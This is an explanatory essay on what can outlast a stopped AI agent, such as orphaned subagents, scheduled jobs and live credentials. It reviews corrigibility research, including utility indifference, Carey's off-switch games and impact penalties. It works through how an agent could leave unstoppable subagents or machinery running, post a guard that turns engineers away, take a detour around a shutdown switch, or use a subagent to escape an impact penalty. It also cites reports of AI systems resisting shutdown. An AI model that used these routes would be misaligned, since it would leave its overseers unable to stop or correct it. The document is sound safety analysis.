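# Subagents, successors and residual effects after a bounded AI task ends

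## What can outlast an AI system that has stopped?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. It plans a step, carries it out with its tools, looks at the result and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, treats this loop as what distinguishes an agent from a model that only answers a prompt. People give agents whole jobs and rely on being able to switch them off. But the programs an agent launched, the messages it sent, the permissions it holds and any other agents it started are separate from it, and some of them can last for days after it is switched off. Theorists were writing about this possibility in 2015, when they imagined agents far more capable than any that existed. It has since become a maintenance problem for companies that run agents.

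Suppose a retailer asks an agent to move its customer database from an old server to a new one. This is a bounded task, a job with a limited goal after which the system should stop. The job is done once the records are on the new server and the website reads them from there. The agent starts three more agents. One copies the records, another rewrites the parts of the website that look customers up, and the last compares the two databases and corrects any row that differs. The first agent also schedules a job that copies the old records over the new ones every night at two, to keep the new database current until the switch. It holds a credential, a digital key that allows writing to both databases, and lets the other three use it. It emails the firm that sends the retailer's newsletter, asking it to change over to the new database by Friday. It also opens a code change, a proposed edit to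 the website's software that waits for a member of staff to approve it.

On Wednesday afternoon an engineer notices something odd in the copied records and presses stop. The agent stops at once. This is what remains on Wednesday evening:

| What the agent set up | Who or what holds it now | What happens if nobody steps in | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three other agents | Their own running sessions | They go on copying, rewriting and correcting | Orphaned agents |
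| Nightly job | The server's scheduler | It runs at two every morning | Scheduled work |
| Request to the newsletter firm | The firm's staff | They change over on Friday, ready or not | Delegated work |
| Credential | The retailer's access system | Anything that has it can still write to both databases | Plain effect |
| Code change | The store of the website's code | A colleague may approve it | Plain effect |

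These leftovers can also combine. Suppose a colleague who has not heard about the stop approves the code change on Thursday morning. The website starts writing to the new database, and a customer's change of address that day is saved there. At two on Friday morning, the nightly job copies the old records over the new ones and restores her old address, even though nobody has disobeyed an instruction. If the agent had still been running, it would have cancelled the job on the day of the switch.

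A parent agent is one that creates or instructs another agent. Here the first agent is the parent, and the three it started are its subagents, each doing part of its work. According to *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), a subagent usually keeps its own working record of the job and returns its results to the parent. In a shutdown, the system itself stops acting, while an abort also brings what the system set in motion to a safe end.

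The engineer's shutdown command went to one running program. Everything in the table is maintained by something other than that program, and continues without any check on whether the agent still exists. Some software works this way on purpose. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a system in which sessions, including those of subagents, keep running after the program that started them disconnects. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives much the same list as the table for the environments in which developers test agents: work passed to another agent, actions scheduled for later, programs that run independently, saved instructions, and access permissions that somebody still has to revoke.

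### Four kinds of leftover

A residual effect is any change or process that continues after the system that caused it has stopped. The term covers every row of the table and does not imply a fault. The retailer, for example, wanted a residual effect, a database on a new server. Residual effects cause trouble when the people in charge would end them but do not know about them, or know about them but cannot end them. What is needed to end one depends on its type.

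An orphaned agent is a subagent still running after its parent has stopped. Reid and colleagues describe subagents that carry on "invisibly and ungoverned" after somebody terminates their supervising agent. An orphan is worse than a forgotten program because it still runs the agent loop. The subagent that corrects mismatched rows can meet an error, try another route and, if the software allows it, start subagents of its own. It also has nobody to report to, even if it discovers that the old database was right and the new one wrong.

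The database agent has no successor yet, but it could easily get one. A successor is an agent or model that replaces the one that built, trained or chose it. When a long job outgrows the amount of text a model can work with at one time, the agent can start a new agent, give it a summary and exit. If the database agent had done this on Tuesday, the engineer's stop on Wednesday would have gone to a program that had already exited. The successor would also have the whole job, whereas each subagent has only part of it and must return a result. The term also covers a much larger case, in which a model helps to design or train the model that replaces it.

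Delegated or scheduled work, such as a nightly job, can also outlast the system. A nightly job has no judgement and does the same thing every night, so it is predictable and easy to cancel once somebody finds it, but finding it is harder. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, a column from a company that sells compliance tools and so has an interest in the problem, suggests sorting an agent's unfinished work by whether anyone can undo it. A half-written draft can be undone in a moment, unlike a payment already sent for processing. The column also describes a surviving process that does harm because the agent's contribution has ended. An agent keeps a customer record up to date, and a separate renewal system reads that record every Monday. Somebody deletes the agent, the renewal system keeps running, and weeks later it sends a quote based on a record that nobody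 has updated since.

Stopping an agent can also trigger a new task. Lu describes a program that launches one when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Engineers commonly use this design for legitimate reasons, such as having a backup take over when the main system stops responding. If such a program is in place, whoever stops the agent has to disable the waiting task first.

The last category is physical or digital effects that do nothing on their own: the copied rows, the text of the email, the open code change and the live credential. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small real case. A coding agent called Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences, and it divided the commands among 20 subagents. Two reported back. The time limit cut off the other 18, five of which had already written source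 files into the shared workspace without telling the main agent. In that run, stopping the subagents still left behind unfinished work that no agent had checked.

Some of these effects are easier to reverse than others. The retailer's staff can close the code change in a second. They can also revoke the credential, unless it is a token that other programs share. The Help Net Security column singles out shared tokens as the awkward case because nobody can say which permissions belonged to the agent. The email has already gone outside the company. Lu's rule is that shutdown can stop only activity that the people shutting the agent down still control, and that once an agent has altered another organisation's system or sent information outside, ending the agent may do nothing to reverse it.

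A credential does nothing by itself, but the three orphaned subagents can write to the databases only while it remains valid. Revoking it might stop all three without anyone having to find them. It might also break the nightly job halfway through a copy.

### Why the matter is pressing now

Li and colleagues ran three current coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, on 354 programming tasks with each agent's own parallel mode switched on. The agents created an average of 6.69 subagents per easy task and 15.84 per hard one. On the hard tasks of the most demanding benchmark, which consists of long stretches of dependent development work, Claude Code created an average of 133.69 subagents per task, with about 25 alive at the peak. The main agent decided during the run when to delegate and to how many subagents, with no number set in advance.

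In the same data, at least two subagents were working at once for 52.7% of the median Claude Code run, compared with 23.9% for Codex and 15.6% for Kimi Code. Someone who stopped the median Claude Code run at a random moment would therefore find two or more subagents still working slightly more than half the time.

These figures are for coding with delegation deliberately enabled, and models differ a good deal in how often they delegate. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes questions about large bodies of code, found that Claude Opus 4.6 started at least one subagent in 96.5% of its attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%, though both had a tool for doing so. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), two other models, Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3, never delegated on the two tasks where the experimenters compared them, despite having permission. Outside programming, the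 firms that Reid and colleagues consulted said that systems of deliberately connected agents were still rare in mid-2026. A retailer whose agent works alone has fewer leftovers, but it still has the nightly job, the credential and the email.

### A system that obeys

Most public worry about shutdown is about AI systems that resist it. According to the news outlet Rudaw, scientists advising the United Nations reported in 2026 that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down. Such a system might disable the stop command, talk its operators out of using it, or hide. It is still acting after being told to stop, and an operator who looks at it can in principle see that.

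The database agent did none of this. It stopped when told to, and the engineer who checks on it finds nothing running, so she is reassured and may look no further. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then confirms that it has lost its access and is no longer doing anything. The article says the drill must be run with agents that work as a team. If only the database agent were tested, it might well pass while three subagents went on editing customer records.

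Corrigibility is the property of tolerating or assisting correction and shutdown by the people in charge. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the notion in *Corrigibility* and asked that it extend to any new agents a system creates. It helps to treat that extension as a separate property, recursive corrigibility, which covers every agent the system creates and the agents those create. On Wednesday's evidence, the database agent has the basic property. Whether it has the recursive one depends on what its subagents do when somebody finds them and tells them to stop, and on whether the agent set them up so that somebody could.

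### Three ways to end up here

One reason an obedient agent may leave subagents running is that its goal ranks finishing the migration above leaving it unfinished, and it chooses its actions accordingly. Such an agent does not need to resist a stop command if it can arrange beforehand for the work to continue after one. For example, it could start subagents that do not respond to the engineer's button, and this can look like ordinary delegation from outside.

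The agent's goal may also give it no reason either to keep its subagents running after a stop or to make sure they end. If linking them to the parent's stop signal takes even an extra minute of work, the agent will skip it. The subagents will then outlive the agent, even though it isn't trying to resist the engineer. The 2015 paper contains a formal version of this case, in which an agent designed to be indifferent to its own shutdown would give up nothing, however small, to make its creations obey the shutdown button.

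The remaining possibility is that nobody specified what should end, which requires nothing unusual about the agent's goal. When the engineer pressed stop, she may or may not have meant the nightly job as well. Cancelling it would let the new database fall behind the old one, but leaving it running would make Friday's overwriting possible. It is also unclear whether the subagent that corrects rows should halt in the middle of a batch or finish the batch first. The word "stop" doesn't settle these questions, so an agent doing its best to comply would have to guess. Reid and colleagues in effect put orphaned subagents in this category, since they trace the problem to gaps in how an organisation keeps track of its agents and manages their life cycles. This seems the most likely explanation for the agents that companies run today, though a log showing three subagents still at work would look the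 same under all three explanations.

One rough way to tell the causes apart is to give the agent a reliable way to make its subagents stop when it stops, and then vary how much time or effort this takes. If the agent only lacked an instruction, telling it to use the mechanism should be enough, and it will keep doing so when that takes a reasonable amount of extra work. An agent that does not care may use the mechanism when it takes no effort, but drop it as soon as it adds a minute. An agent whose goal favours continued work has a reason to avoid the mechanism even when it takes no effort, but also a reason to use it while it expects to be tested.

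## Why would a system that accepts its own shutdown build agents that do not?

Soares and colleagues were trying to design an agent that would let people switch it off. They wrote down how an ideal agent should treat its shutdown button, then looked for a goal that would make it behave that way. An agent with their best candidate goal stops when people press the button, but it has no reason to make sure that the things it builds will stop. It links its subagents to the button when this takes no extra time, and drops the link once keeping it would take a minute.

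The agents in this work are expected utility maximisers. Such an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and it takes the action with the highest average number, weighting each outcome by its probability. Nobody can read a utility function off a language model. Soares and colleagues meant their set-up as a toy model for studying incentives and did not expect engineers to fit shutdown buttons like these to real machines. In the toy model, it is possible to explain exactly why the agent chooses as it does, which nobody can yet do for the database agent.

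### Five requirements and a button

They set five requirements for the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button:

1. The agent should want to shut down once somebody presses the button.
2. It should have no motive to prevent a press.
3. It should have no motive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It should build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
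5. In all other respects it should pursue its normal goal.

The fourth requirement is recursive corrigibility, cut down to the case of a single button.

In the model, the agent first takes an action, a1, which stands for everything it does before the programmers decide whether to press the button, including building other agents. The agent observes their decision, then takes a second action, a2, which may be to shut down. Since a1 can make a press more or less likely, the agent chooses a1 by working out what it would do next in either case.

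The model has two goals. The normal goal, UN, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want. They want a shutdown button because UN may contain mistakes. The shutdown goal, US, gives a high score for stopping and a low one for carrying on. It also has to take a1 into account, because whether everything has stopped depends on what the agent built earlier. The paper assumes US is given, although it acknowledges that defining a safe shutdown is a hard problem.

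The obvious way to combine the goals is to count UN, the score for normal work, if nobody presses the shutdown button, and US, the score for a clean shutdown, if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 100, a clean shutdown is worth 0 and the probability of a press is 0.3. An agent that leaves the button alone expects 70. If it can talk the programmers out of pressing by giving up 10 units of its normal work, it expects 90, so it has a reason to do that. If a clean shutdown is worth 200 instead, leaving the button alone averages 130, while provoking a press guarantees 200. Soares and colleagues prove that the first failure occurs whenever the shutdown score is too low and the second whenever it is too high. The second is worse, since an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that people press it.

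In this simple case, a shutdown score of exactly 100 would remove both motives. But the programmers do not know in advance how much the agent can achieve, and that amount changes as it works. If the agent won a lottery, its normal work would be worth more than the shutdown score, and it would again have a reason to avoid shutdown.

### The correction term

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed a way round this in 2010. Utility indifference is a correction to an agent's goal that makes shutdown and continued operation worth the same to it. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent still counts UN if nobody presses. If somebody does, it counts US plus a number f that depends on its first action:

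f(a1) = E[UN given no press] − E[US given press]

E stands for the average the agent expects after taking a1. The first part is a bonus equal to everything the agent would have expected to achieve if nobody had pressed. The second part takes away whatever it expects to score on the shutdown goal. Adding f to the agent's expected score after a press gives

E[US given press] + E[UN given no press] − E[US given press] = E[UN given no press]

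which is also its expected score without a press. Because both cases are worth the same, the probability of a press no longer affects the total. An agent whose normal work is worth 100 now expects 100 whether the programmers are certain to leave the button alone or very likely to press it. Spending 10 units to influence them would leave it with 90 either way.

The agent still stops when told to. By the time it chooses its second action, f is a fixed number, so only the shutdown goal affects which action it picks. Before any press, though, it acts exactly like an agent that has only the normal goal and is sure that nobody will press the button. It doesn't believe that nobody will press, and could report the true odds if asked, but those odds don't affect what it does.

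The agent still has one motive to tamper with its shutdown button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent judges this plan by the cases where the button isn't pressed, and in all of those the coin landed heads, so it values the plan at 10 and builds the arm. By the same reasoning, it would dismantle an arm that pressed the button on heads, and it would have a motive to influence programmers who tended to shut it down after good news. Soares and colleagues thought this might be fixable if the agent reasoned about what its actions cause, rather than what it could infer from the button not being pressed. They were less hopeful about fixing the problem with the agent's own creations.

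### The construction machinery

In the paper's example, an agent on a building project has to write the software for self-driving heavy machinery. It can make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button, or it can leave that part out. Suppose the halting software takes slightly longer and lowers the normal-goal score by 1, while machines that keep working after a press score −1,000 on the shutdown goal. The probability of a press is 0.3 in both cases. These numbers are invented, but the structure is the paper's.

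| | Unstoppable machinery | Stoppable machinery |
|---|---|---|
| UN, if nobody presses | 100 | 99 |
| US, if somebody presses | −1,000 | 0 |
| Correction f | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 | 99 − 0 = 99 |
| Value after a press, with f | −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 | 0 + 99 = 99 |
| Overall value, with f | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 = 100 | 0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 99 = 99 |
| Overall value, without f | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −230 | 0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 0 = 69.3 |

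The indifferent agent compares 100 with 99 and builds the unstoppable machinery. If somebody then presses the button, the agent shuts down at once, as the first requirement demands, but the diggers keep digging. The agent would make the same choice if a press were nearly certain or if the damage were worse. If the unstoppable machines scored −1,000,000 on the shutdown goal, f would rise to 1,000,100 and the total would still be 100. The paper's Theorem 6 shows that, between two first actions, the agent takes the one that is better for its normal goal, however small the gain and however large the loss on the shutdown goal.

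If stoppable and unstoppable machinery both scored 100 on the normal goal, the agent would have no preference between them and might well build the stoppable kind. The theorem therefore does not imply that the agent is averse to stoppable machinery.

Without f, the agent builds the stoppable machinery, since 69.3 beats −230, but it again has a motive to prevent a press. It now loses 99 units if the button is pressed, and it would give up as much as 29.7 units of its normal goal for a sure way to prevent that. If it gained enough control over its own button, it would also switch to unstoppable machinery. Let q be the probability of a press after the agent has done what it can to avoid one. Compared with stoppable machinery, unstoppable machinery gains 1 unit if nobody presses and loses 1,000 if somebody does, so the agent prefers it when 1 − q > 1,000q, or q < 1/1,001.

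*A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a forum post published some years later, starts from the worry that an agent following its normal goal until its shutdown button is pressed might create child agents that resist shutdown. One commenter on the post claims that the 2015 approach has "critical mathematical mistakes" and that nobody could implement it, citing a simulation by Koen Holtman, a later writer on the problem. That may be right for agents that act many times, because f must then be recalculated for every possible history. In the three-step model, the algebra can be checked by hand, and it holds as long as the button could be either pressed or left unpressed after each action.

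### A refund that covers everything

The trouble comes from the minus sign in front of US. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the rule of thumb "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Because of this sign, the correction grows with the harm the agent's creations would do after the shutdown button is pressed. It works like an insurance policy that refunds the whole cost of any crash, which leaves the holder no financial reason to pay for brakes.

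Suppose the programmers calculated f once, for the stoppable machinery, and fixed it at 99. Unstoppable machinery would then be worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−1,000 + 99), or −200.3, against 99 for the stoppable kind. The agent would therefore build stoppable machinery and would not mind a press. But if the project doubled in value the following month, continuing would be worth 198 and a press still only 99, so the agent would want to block the button. Recalculating f removes that motive, but it also removes the agent's reason to build stoppable machinery, because the agent can foresee that the new f will make up for any loss from the unstoppable kind. An agent could instead ignore the coming recalculation and judge everything by today's f. According to Arbital, such an agent would be inconsistent over time, because it would not approve of later versions of itself that use a different value.

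Another option is to give the goals fixed weights, say 0.75 for the normal goal and 0.25 for the shutdown goal, instead of using the probability of a press. In the machinery example, the unstoppable kind is then worth 75 − 250 = −175 and the stoppable kind 74.25, so the agent builds the stoppable kind. Because the weights are fixed, it also has no motive to make a press more or less likely for its own sake. However, Arbital describes a flaw in which the agent buys a lottery ticket and commits itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses. The ticket has then won in every case without a press, and those cases have a weight of 0.75, so the agent acts as though it had a 75% chance of winning. This is the same problem as in the coin and arm example, although this design does take into account what its machinery will do.

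### What should a stoppable subagent cost?

Soares and colleagues see a tension between the requirement about subagents and the last requirement, that the agent otherwise pursue its normal goal. Read strictly, the last requirement means that until somebody presses the button, the agent should do exactly what a pure UN maximiser would do. A pure UN maximiser builds the unstoppable machinery to gain 1 unit, so no correction can make the agent meet the last requirement and also refrain from building the machinery.

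The last requirement could be read less strictly, so that the agent pursues its normal goal as well as it can among the plans that keep everything stoppable. The right answer would then be 99. This reading still requires a decision about how much of the normal goal the agent may give up, which is easy when the loss is one unit in a hundred but would be hard if it were sixty. Soares and colleagues reject preserving the ability to shut down "at all costs", because an agent that did so might keep spending resources to check that it could still shut down. They leave open how much the agent should give up. They also decline to add a penalty for building unstoppable agents, since they expect a capable agent to search for whatever the penalty fails to cover.

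The main difficulty seems to be that the two goals need some rate of exchange, and the 2015 correction in effect sets it at zero for everything that happens after the shutdown button is pressed. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, studied an agent that pursues one reward until a set moment and a different one afterwards, with a one-off corrective reward at the changeover. They noticed that the agent would lose nothing by deleting the correction, so its goal gives it no reason to keep the mechanism in place. They suggested cancelling slightly less than all of the later reward, which would set the rate slightly above zero and leave the agent with a small stake in that reward.

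They proposed this to protect the correction itself, but the same change can be applied to the choice of machinery. Suppose f cancels only 99% of the shutdown goal. The unstoppable machines are then worth 100 − 0.3 × 10 = 97, against 99 for the stoppable ones, so the agent builds the stoppable ones. With these numbers, it does so whenever more than a third of one per cent is left uncancelled. This protection has a small margin. If the halting software lowered the score by 4 units instead of 1, the stoppable machines would be worth 96 and the agent would build the unstoppable ones again. Leaving part of the shutdown goal uncancelled also gives the agent an interest in whether the button is pressed. If a clean shutdown scored 50 instead of 0, a press would be worth half a unit more than no press, and the agent would have a slight motive to cause one.

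### Armstrong's own version

Armstrong published his own account in the same year as the joint paper. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines the stop signal travelling along a wire. At some point on the wire a random event either lets the signal through or blocks it, and the designers make blocking extremely unlikely. They then adjust the agent's goal so that it values the two results equally. He extends this from shutdown to any change of goal. When the signal tells an agent with goal u to adopt goal v, its utility becomes

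v − E[v given the change] + E[u given a blocked signal]

plus constants left over from earlier changes. The agent pursues u wholeheartedly until the change and v wholeheartedly after it, and gains nothing by helping or hindering the signal.

According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's version avoids the failure with the machinery but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, which leads it into bad gambles. Suppose somebody offers it a bet that costs 80 and pays 100 if its work continues without a stop. With a 0.3 chance of a stop, the bet loses 10 on average. The agent gives weight only to the cases where the signal fails, so it counts a gain of 20 and accepts. Anyone who knew this could take money from it repeatedly. The design in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* has a similar weakness. One commenter there says this is not necessarily a deal-breaker, because people should expect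 a corrigible agent to be inefficient in some ways. Another objects that a solution to the shutdown problem should not make the agent act on false beliefs at all.

Armstrong's published version probably does not deserve the credit Soares and colleagues give it. In a footnote, he names two open issues with the indifference approach: the agent might have no motive to preserve the part of itself that updates its values, and it could create subagents without that part. He thinks a small tweak to the framework may resolve both. He also says that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value in future for a tiny gain now, and calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it. Applying his formula to the machinery gives −1,000 + 1,000 + 100 = 100 for the unstoppable kind and 99 for the stoppable kind, the same ranking as before. Soares and colleagues give their verdict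 in one sentence, without a derivation, and cite his paper as forthcoming, so they may have been referring to an earlier draft.

In September 2015, Armstrong treated the problem as unsolved in a short forum post, *The subagent problem is really hard*. He wrote that installing an off button is trivial and that people can motivate an AI to let them push it, but that even an AI with a motive to shut itself down has no reason to give its subagents the same motive. He saw the same problem with other ways of limiting an AI. An AI whose goal is to achieve something within a fixed number of computer cycles can succeed by spending a few of them building a subagent that pursues the same result without the limit. An AI that has to stay inside a sealed computer can stay there and plan an unsealed copy.

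A commenter in a forum discussion of an indifference design suggested that the agent might build a subagent to protect it from interference while it "goes to sleep". The agent could do this without the wish to survive that indifference is supposed to remove. Suppose a crude guard on the building site keeps away both thieves and engineers. It adds 2 units to the agent's score on its normal goal as long as nobody presses the button. Turning the engineers away after a press would score very badly on the shutdown goal, but f offsets that entire loss. The agent therefore builds the guard for the 2 units, although it would not have used any resources to protect itself from the button. Participants in the discussion accepted that the design still allowed the agent to create subagents devoted to its normal goal, and that doing so would not hurt the agent.

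### Agents that learn what people want

All of these designs give the agent a fixed goal and then try to make it tolerate interruption. A different approach is to leave the agent unsure what people value and have it learn from their behavior. An order to stop would then be evidence that continuing is a bad idea, so the agent would obey without any special shutdown goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown, in a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), that such agents can respond to human direction without code written for that purpose.

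Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty alone would make an agent accept shutdown. They describe an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers assume they can tell it when they are dissatisfied. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) expresses this kind of doubt as a series of small numerical games.

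In Carey's first game, an AI system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a gamble worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on a fact that only the human knows. The human recommends an option before the system chooses. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the system's formula for turning facts into value. The faulty system calculates that the gamble is worth either 2 or 54, so it gambles whatever the human recommends, because even 2 is better than 1. This produces the loss of 50 in 5% of games, which takes 2.5 off the average. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever they recommend.

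Carey then added an off switch that the human can use once the system has started on the gamble, but it made no difference. The faulty system treats an order to stop as information about the hidden fact, and it rates stopping no higher than carrying on under either version of that fact. The result improved only when he hard-coded a rule to obey the order. The human could then recommend the safe option and order a stop if the system gambled anyway. This strategy is worth 1 when the formula is right and 0 when it is wrong, or 0.9 on average.

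The gain disappeared again when the system could reach the gamble by a route that avoided the point where the switch works. Carey tried two ways of rewarding it for staying on the path with the switch. A large reward for shutting down made it shut down every time, even when it was working properly, so the game was worth nothing. The second was a simple form of indifference, in which shutting down gives the system the reward it would have expected from continuing from the switch. This worked if the detour slightly reduced the system's reward. If the detour brought even a trivial gain, for example because the system could use parts of the shutdown mechanism for something else, it always took the detour. Carey points out that the detour can also represent a system removing its own ability to shut down, and concludes that this form of indifference does not preserve shutdown in subagents either.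 A trivial gain also determines the outcome in the case of the machinery, although Carey's system learns its values and the 2015 agent has them written in.

Keeping the system exactly balanced between shutting down and continuing at every moment does not help much. It would often have no best action, and if it deferred to the human whenever two options tied, it would defer whenever it could shut down, which defeats the purpose of letting it act alone.

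The games show only that such failures are possible, and Carey chose the one-in-ten chance of a wrong sign. Supporters of value learning can reply that if an agent also doubted its own formula, it would take the order to stop more seriously. Carey accepts that the reassuring theorems hold when the system reasons about human values without error. But he objects that a shutdown button is meant for cases where something has gone wrong, and that an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute. He makes the same objection to a proposal under which the system obeys its human for a trial period and then acts alone only if it has predicted the human's choices well. A system that cannot distinguish between two actions, one good and one bad, would pass this trial with a perfect score and then take the bad one every time.

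Carey wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could verify and that would override the rest of the system, however wrong the rest was. The system should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thought this was feasible within the same framework, but he did not build it. Six years later, Carey and Everitt (2023) gave part of an answer in *Human Control*. They define a property called shutdown instructability and prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harm to the user. They also analyse three earlier algorithms for human control and a new one. Their definition gives designers an exact target, but a proof that a design meets it applies only to the system as its designers describe it, and Carey's games were about systems whose designers had made a mistake in the description.

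## Why can an agent evade an impact penalty by building a second agent?

Utility indifference and value learning both concern how an agent responds to an order to stop, whereas an impact penalty is meant to work before any order comes. It lowers the agent's reward when the agent changes the world, or its own power over the world, relative to a baseline, so that a large side effect loses the agent more reward than the task earns. In February 2020, Armstrong published a series of forum posts arguing that, under the penalties researchers had studied most, an agent could often use a subagent to avoid the penalty entirely. For example, if three orphaned agents go on rewriting a customer database, the agent that started them might not be penalized, even though the penalty is meant to discourage such changes.

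### Three ways to measure impact

Armstrong had helped to start this line of work. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, begin with harmless-sounding goals such as filtering the spam in one account. A weak system would sort the messages, but a very powerful one could get the same result by shutting down the internet. Designers could write a list of forbidden side effects, but the list would have to grow with the system's abilities. Armstrong and Levinstein prefer to penalise large effects of every kind, so the agent's utility becomes

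U = u − μ × impact

where u is the score for the task and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They put a ceiling on u and none on the penalty, so that the agent cannot buy unlimited disruption with a very high score.

Armstrong and Levinstein call one way of measuring impact "twenty billion questions". The designers choose millions or billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The agent estimates how likely each combination of values is if it is switched on and if it is not. The penalty is the largest gap between the two probabilities for any combination. If one combination has a probability of 0.02 without the agent and 0.05 with it, and no other gap is larger, the penalty is 0.03. No single fact matters much, and the designers need not define any of them precisely.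 Armstrong and Levinstein assume that an agent could not gain great power without disturbing some of these facts. A system that already controlled the world could set every value as it liked, so the penalty has to stop it before then.

Researchers at DeepMind measured something closer to the agent, namely which situations it can still bring about. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, take every possible state of the environment and work out how easily the agent could reach it, both from where things stand now and from the baseline. The penalty is the average loss:

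penalty = average over all states x of max(reach(x from baseline) − reach(x from now), 0)

Suppose a room holds three vases, each either whole or broken, so there are eight possible states. The agent can break vases but cannot mend them. If it breaks one, it can never again reach four of the eight states, and the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. If it breaks all three, it loses seven states and the penalty is 0.875. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases. An agent penalized that way would have no reason to spare the other two vases after breaking the first.

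Alex Turner and colleagues generalised this in attainable utility preservation. The designers pick a set of other goals, known as auxiliary rewards, which the agent is not supposed to pursue. For each auxiliary reward r, V_r is the highest score the agent could expect if it dropped its task and pursued r instead. Then

penalty = average over all r of |V_r(baseline) − V_r(now)|

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner described starting from a partial goal, such as crossing a room, that doesn't mention breaking things. The penalty then covers whatever the designers forgot to mention. The early experiments used random auxiliary rewards. The reasoning, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), is that an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals probably also has a large effect on the true goal.

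Relative reachability penalizes only losses in what an agent can achieve. Attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains, because an agent that can suddenly achieve far more than before has probably acquired power. Both are "indexical", Armstrong's term for measures that refer to one agent's own abilities. A measure based on the Shanghai closing numbers is not indexical, because a change in them counts the same whoever caused it.

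### Compared with what?

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated toy restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent doesn't interfere. However, this baseline can give an agent a motive to undo its own good work. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version in which nobody ever switched the system on. As with the stop signal in Armstrong's indifference design, the start signal has a tiny chance of failing, so never being switched on is a real possibility to which the agent can assign probabilities.

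The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had taken the same earlier actions but done nothing in place of its most recent one. Doing nothing is an action, written ∅, which in Krakovna and colleagues' definition has the same effect as switching the agent off for that turn. An agent that has shut down is therefore doing ∅ on every turn. From then on, its actual state and its baseline state are identical, so its penalty is zero whatever happens around it.

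This causes a problem even without subagents. When the retailer's database agent schedules its nightly job, no record changes on that turn. By the time the job runs, it is already part of the comparison state, so the agent isn't penalized for the records the job overwrites. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a vase that an agent places on a conveyor belt, from which it will fall a few turns later. Their remedy is the inaction rollout, in which the agent simulates what would happen if it did nothing for one turn, two turns and so on, starting from the actual state and again from the comparison state. It takes a discounted average of its prospects along each simulated future and is penalized for the difference between the two averages. The vase breaks in the future that starts from the actual state and survives in the other, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase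 on the belt.

### Armstrong's grid

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), the fullest version of Armstrong's argument, uses a robot on a grid. The robot, A, moves one square per turn. It can assemble three parts next to it into a second robot, SA, with the same abilities. A earns a reward R0 of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button to the east. A reward of 1 that is t turns away is worth γᵗ now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Armstrong doesn't specify γ, but 0.9 makes the arithmetic easy.

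The penalty is based on another reward, R, which pays 1 the first time any robot steps on the red button. A is not trying to earn R, but R is the only auxiliary reward in an attainable utility penalty, so it stands for A's power. As a reason to worry about the red button, Armstrong suggests assuming that a robot lingering near it might escape into the real world. V is what A could expect from R if it gave up its task and went straight to the red button. When the button is d turns away, V = γᵈ. A starts eight turns away, so V = γ⁸, or about 0.43. The penalty D is the gap between V now and V in the baseline, and A maximises R0 − ωD, where ω is the weight on the penalty.

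Under the stepwise baseline, A can build SA without incurring a penalty. A stands still and assembles SA's body without legs. A's best route to the red button is still to walk there itself, which takes eight turns, so V is 0.43 whether A adds another part or waits. Before attaching the legs, A installs a short program that makes SA do nothing for two turns and then do whatever A wants done. Activating SA also leaves V unchanged, because A could still set off for the red button while SA stood idle. A then does ∅ forever, which keeps the penalty at zero, and after two turns SA can do anything without A incurring a penalty.

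The two idle turns are enough if A could reach the red button in that time. Armstrong gives a more general method for a button further away. If A heads for the red button, SA helps or hinders it just enough to keep V unchanged. As soon as A does anything else, SA can do as it likes. A never heads for the red button, so SA never has to help or hinder it.

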